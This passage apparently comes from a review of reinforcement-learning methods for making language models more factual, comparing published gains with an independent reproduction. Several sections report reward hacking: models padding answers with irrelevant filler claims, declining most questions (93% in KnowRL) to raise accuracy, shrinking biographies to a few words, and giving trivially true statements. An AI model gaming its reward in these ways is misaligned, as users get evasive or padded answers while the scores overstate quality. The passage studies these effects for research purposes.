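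The first term makes this behaviour almost inevitable. A model that says only that it doesn't know makes no claims, so it scores 0/(0 + 1) = 0, the same as if it had invented everything. Thirteen true statements about gardening score 13/14, or 0.93. The relevance term could add at most 0.1 to the honest "I don't know", far too little to close the gap.

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in about two fifths of the long answers from each method they tested that still wrote at length. Removing claims that a language model judged irrelevant lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. These drops are upper limits, because when the model judged a claim irrelevant, people agreed only 55% of the time.

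The untrained model also wrote filler, so the reward can't be the only cause. The filter removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and only 1.1 from those of the model trained with the full reward. But Amatya and colleagues' training run was short, and they found that answers with more filler earned higher rewards, so longer training might increase the amount of filler.

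### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues' method. They could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five. When they applied each method to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on the same questions, none gave a substantial gain over the original model.

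In the reproduction, FLAME held up best on accuracy. Its biographies were 2.6 points more precise than those of a model given ordinary preference training, compared with a published gain of 5.6 points. The reproduction did not support the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness, since an AI judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, against the published 51.2%. The reproduction had to use substitute reward models and a newer judge, so the method may not account for the whole gap. The reproduction also confirmed that ordinary preference training lowers precision on biographies, from 53.9% to 51.6%.

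Other methods raised their scores mainly by answering less. KnowRL trains a model on short questions, with 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being correct is above two thirds. The released KnowRL model's reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure leaves out the questions it declined. Out of 500 questions, it declined 93%, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. FAITH, another method built around short answers, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision on biographies in the common test, but each biography contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims.

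FactAlign labels individual sentences as well as whole answers. Its released model made 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for its starting model, so it became more accurate while making about as many claims. But when Amatya and colleagues repeated the training on a smaller model, without some of the original data, the smaller model's score fell.

In the reproduction, precision with Chen and colleagues' reward rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on other factual requests, while the number of supported claims fell slightly. The published gains in precision were about 20 points on both. The reproduction is not a fair test of the full method because it used 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. It also followed the released settings, in which λ is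 zero, so it does not measure the effect of rewarding detail. Each method was trained only once.

Training with Chen and colleagues' method had a side effect on short questions. Out of 1,000, the untrained model answered 154 wrongly and declined most of the rest, while the trained model answered 534 wrongly. The initial fine-tuning alone had raised the number to 530, so reinforcement learning was not responsible. Fine-tuning on the most accurate long answers evidently taught the model to attempt questions it had previously declined.

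Another rerun, in *Only Say What You Know*, also found little improvement in precision. Training Llama 3.1 8B with a VeriScore reward that included detail and relevance left average precision at 63%, while recall rose from 68% to 81%. Because the model gave more information at the same precision, it presumably also made more false claims.

### No reward for an answer with any error

A stricter reward gives nothing to an answer that contains even one error. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a language model found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This avoids penalising true but obscure facts that the pages don't mention, but it also misses invented claims that the pages don't contradict.

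This reward gives no credit for detail, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the model from shrinking its answers to a sentence. Ideal training would multiply the probability of every answer that passes by the same factor, e^(1/β), which is enormous when β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.001. The ideal model therefore gives only answers that pass, in the same proportions as before. Answers still tend to get shorter, because short answers pass more often. If answers of 10 and 30 claims start out equally likely, and each claim has a 95% chance of being right, ideal training would make the short answer almost three times as likely as the long one.

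The reward removed almost only false claims. Biographies by Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6 and errors from about 21 to 5. Cutting true and false claims in equal proportion would have removed nearly five correct ones. On general requests, the model's length-adjusted win rate was 54.7% before training and 53.9% after. With a VeriScore reward it dropped to 42.2%, partly because the model resorted to general, trivially true statements. The description of that VeriScore run mentions no relevance term, which had protected the win rate in the earlier experiment.

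The same study also used an AI judge's score for overall quality as the reward, a close stand-in for ordinary preference training. With this reward, the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies rose from 76% to 80%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. The starting model, algorithm and test were the same, so the rise is probably due to the reward.

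When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the drift penalty, the model learned to earn the all-or-nothing reward with very short, uninformative answers. The gains from this reward may depend on the exact training setup. The rerun in *Only Say What You Know* raised Qwen3-8B's average precision by only about two points, and its precision on biographies fell by one point.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tried an all-or-nothing reward with no drift penalty. An answer scored 1 only if every claim had support, and lost up to 0.2 for giving little information. Multiplying the published claim counts by the share of correct claims gives the following averages per answer:

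| Model and test | True claims before | True claims after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

On biographies, where the models knew little, strict checking removed many errors and almost no true claims. Some of the errors disappeared because the models declined to answer, Qwen for about 30% of the people and MiMo for about 20%. On LongFact, where nearly everything the models wrote was already correct, each model made five or six fewer true claims and about two fewer errors. A reader who wants a full explanation of a familiar subject might reasonably prefer the answers from before training.

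Wang and colleagues also tried to restore the lost detail. Rewarding the number of claims, whether true or false, made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-answer tests. When they instead rewarded answers that an AI judge found more informative than the original model's, the number of claims did not noticeably increase. They suspect the judge already preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors.

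### Answers limited to what the model knows

Another approach lets the model think of doubtful facts but leave them out of the answer. In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* introduced calibration-aware generation, which trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it answers. For the training examples, VeriScore checked the claims in each reasoning step, and a step counted as reliable if the share of supported claims was above a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, keeping what the reliable steps supported, softening or dropping what depended on unreliable ones, and adding nothing new.

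The paper derives the ideal threshold from the value of a true claim and the harm of a false one. The result matches the cut-off in the small model of incentives when the detection rate is 100%. In practice, the researchers chose the threshold by trial. Lower thresholds kept more information but also more false claims, while higher ones discarded useful facts.

Qwen3-8B's average precision across five sets of questions rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Precision rose most on biographies, from 30.7% to 45.6%. The model then went through another round of training, in which it learned from a larger model. This recovered about half of the lost recall and kept most of the gain in precision. Llama 3.1 8B improved in both precision and recall.

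The finished answers from the Qwen models were 56% to 63% shorter, a much larger cut than you would expect from the fall in recall. Recall is capped, so a model can drop many true claims beyond the target number without lowering its score. Some of the deleted text must also have been false or contained no factual claims. On ordinary chat questions, an AI judge usually preferred the new answers, but it assessed fluency, coherence and accuracy, not completeness.

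Li and colleagues tried to reward detail and restraint together by working out in advance what a model knows. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the untrained model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist of facts the model could evidently produce. They used the supported and refuted claims to train a second model that estimates whether a new claim is true without searching. The resulting knowledge-consistency reward has three main parts:

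- the share of the checklist that an answer covers
- its accuracy on the checklist facts it mentions
- the average estimated truth of all its claims

They then varied the weights of the three parts. The results below are for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on LongFact, with claim counts estimated from recall and precision as before.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Errors | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
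| Untrained model | 68.5% | 39 | 18 | |
| Checklist only | 67.2% | 47 | 23 | 95.0% |
| Estimated truth only | 79.3% | 41 | 11 | 36.8% |
| All three parts | 70.4% | 50 | 21 | 94.6% |

The checklist rewarded only true facts that the model had already produced, yet errors rose and precision fell on three of the four benchmarks. The checklist reward did not penalise false claims about anything not on the list. Rewarding estimated truth alone cut errors by about 40%, but the judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The win rates near 95% are less impressive than they look, because the comparison was with a raw model with no chat training.

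With all three parts, the model made about eleven more true claims per answer than before training, but also about three more false ones. On LongWiki, a harder set of biographical and encyclopedic questions, the same reward led the model to give slightly more information with fewer errors, as precision rose from 43.5% to 55.2% and recall from 66.1% to 68.1%.
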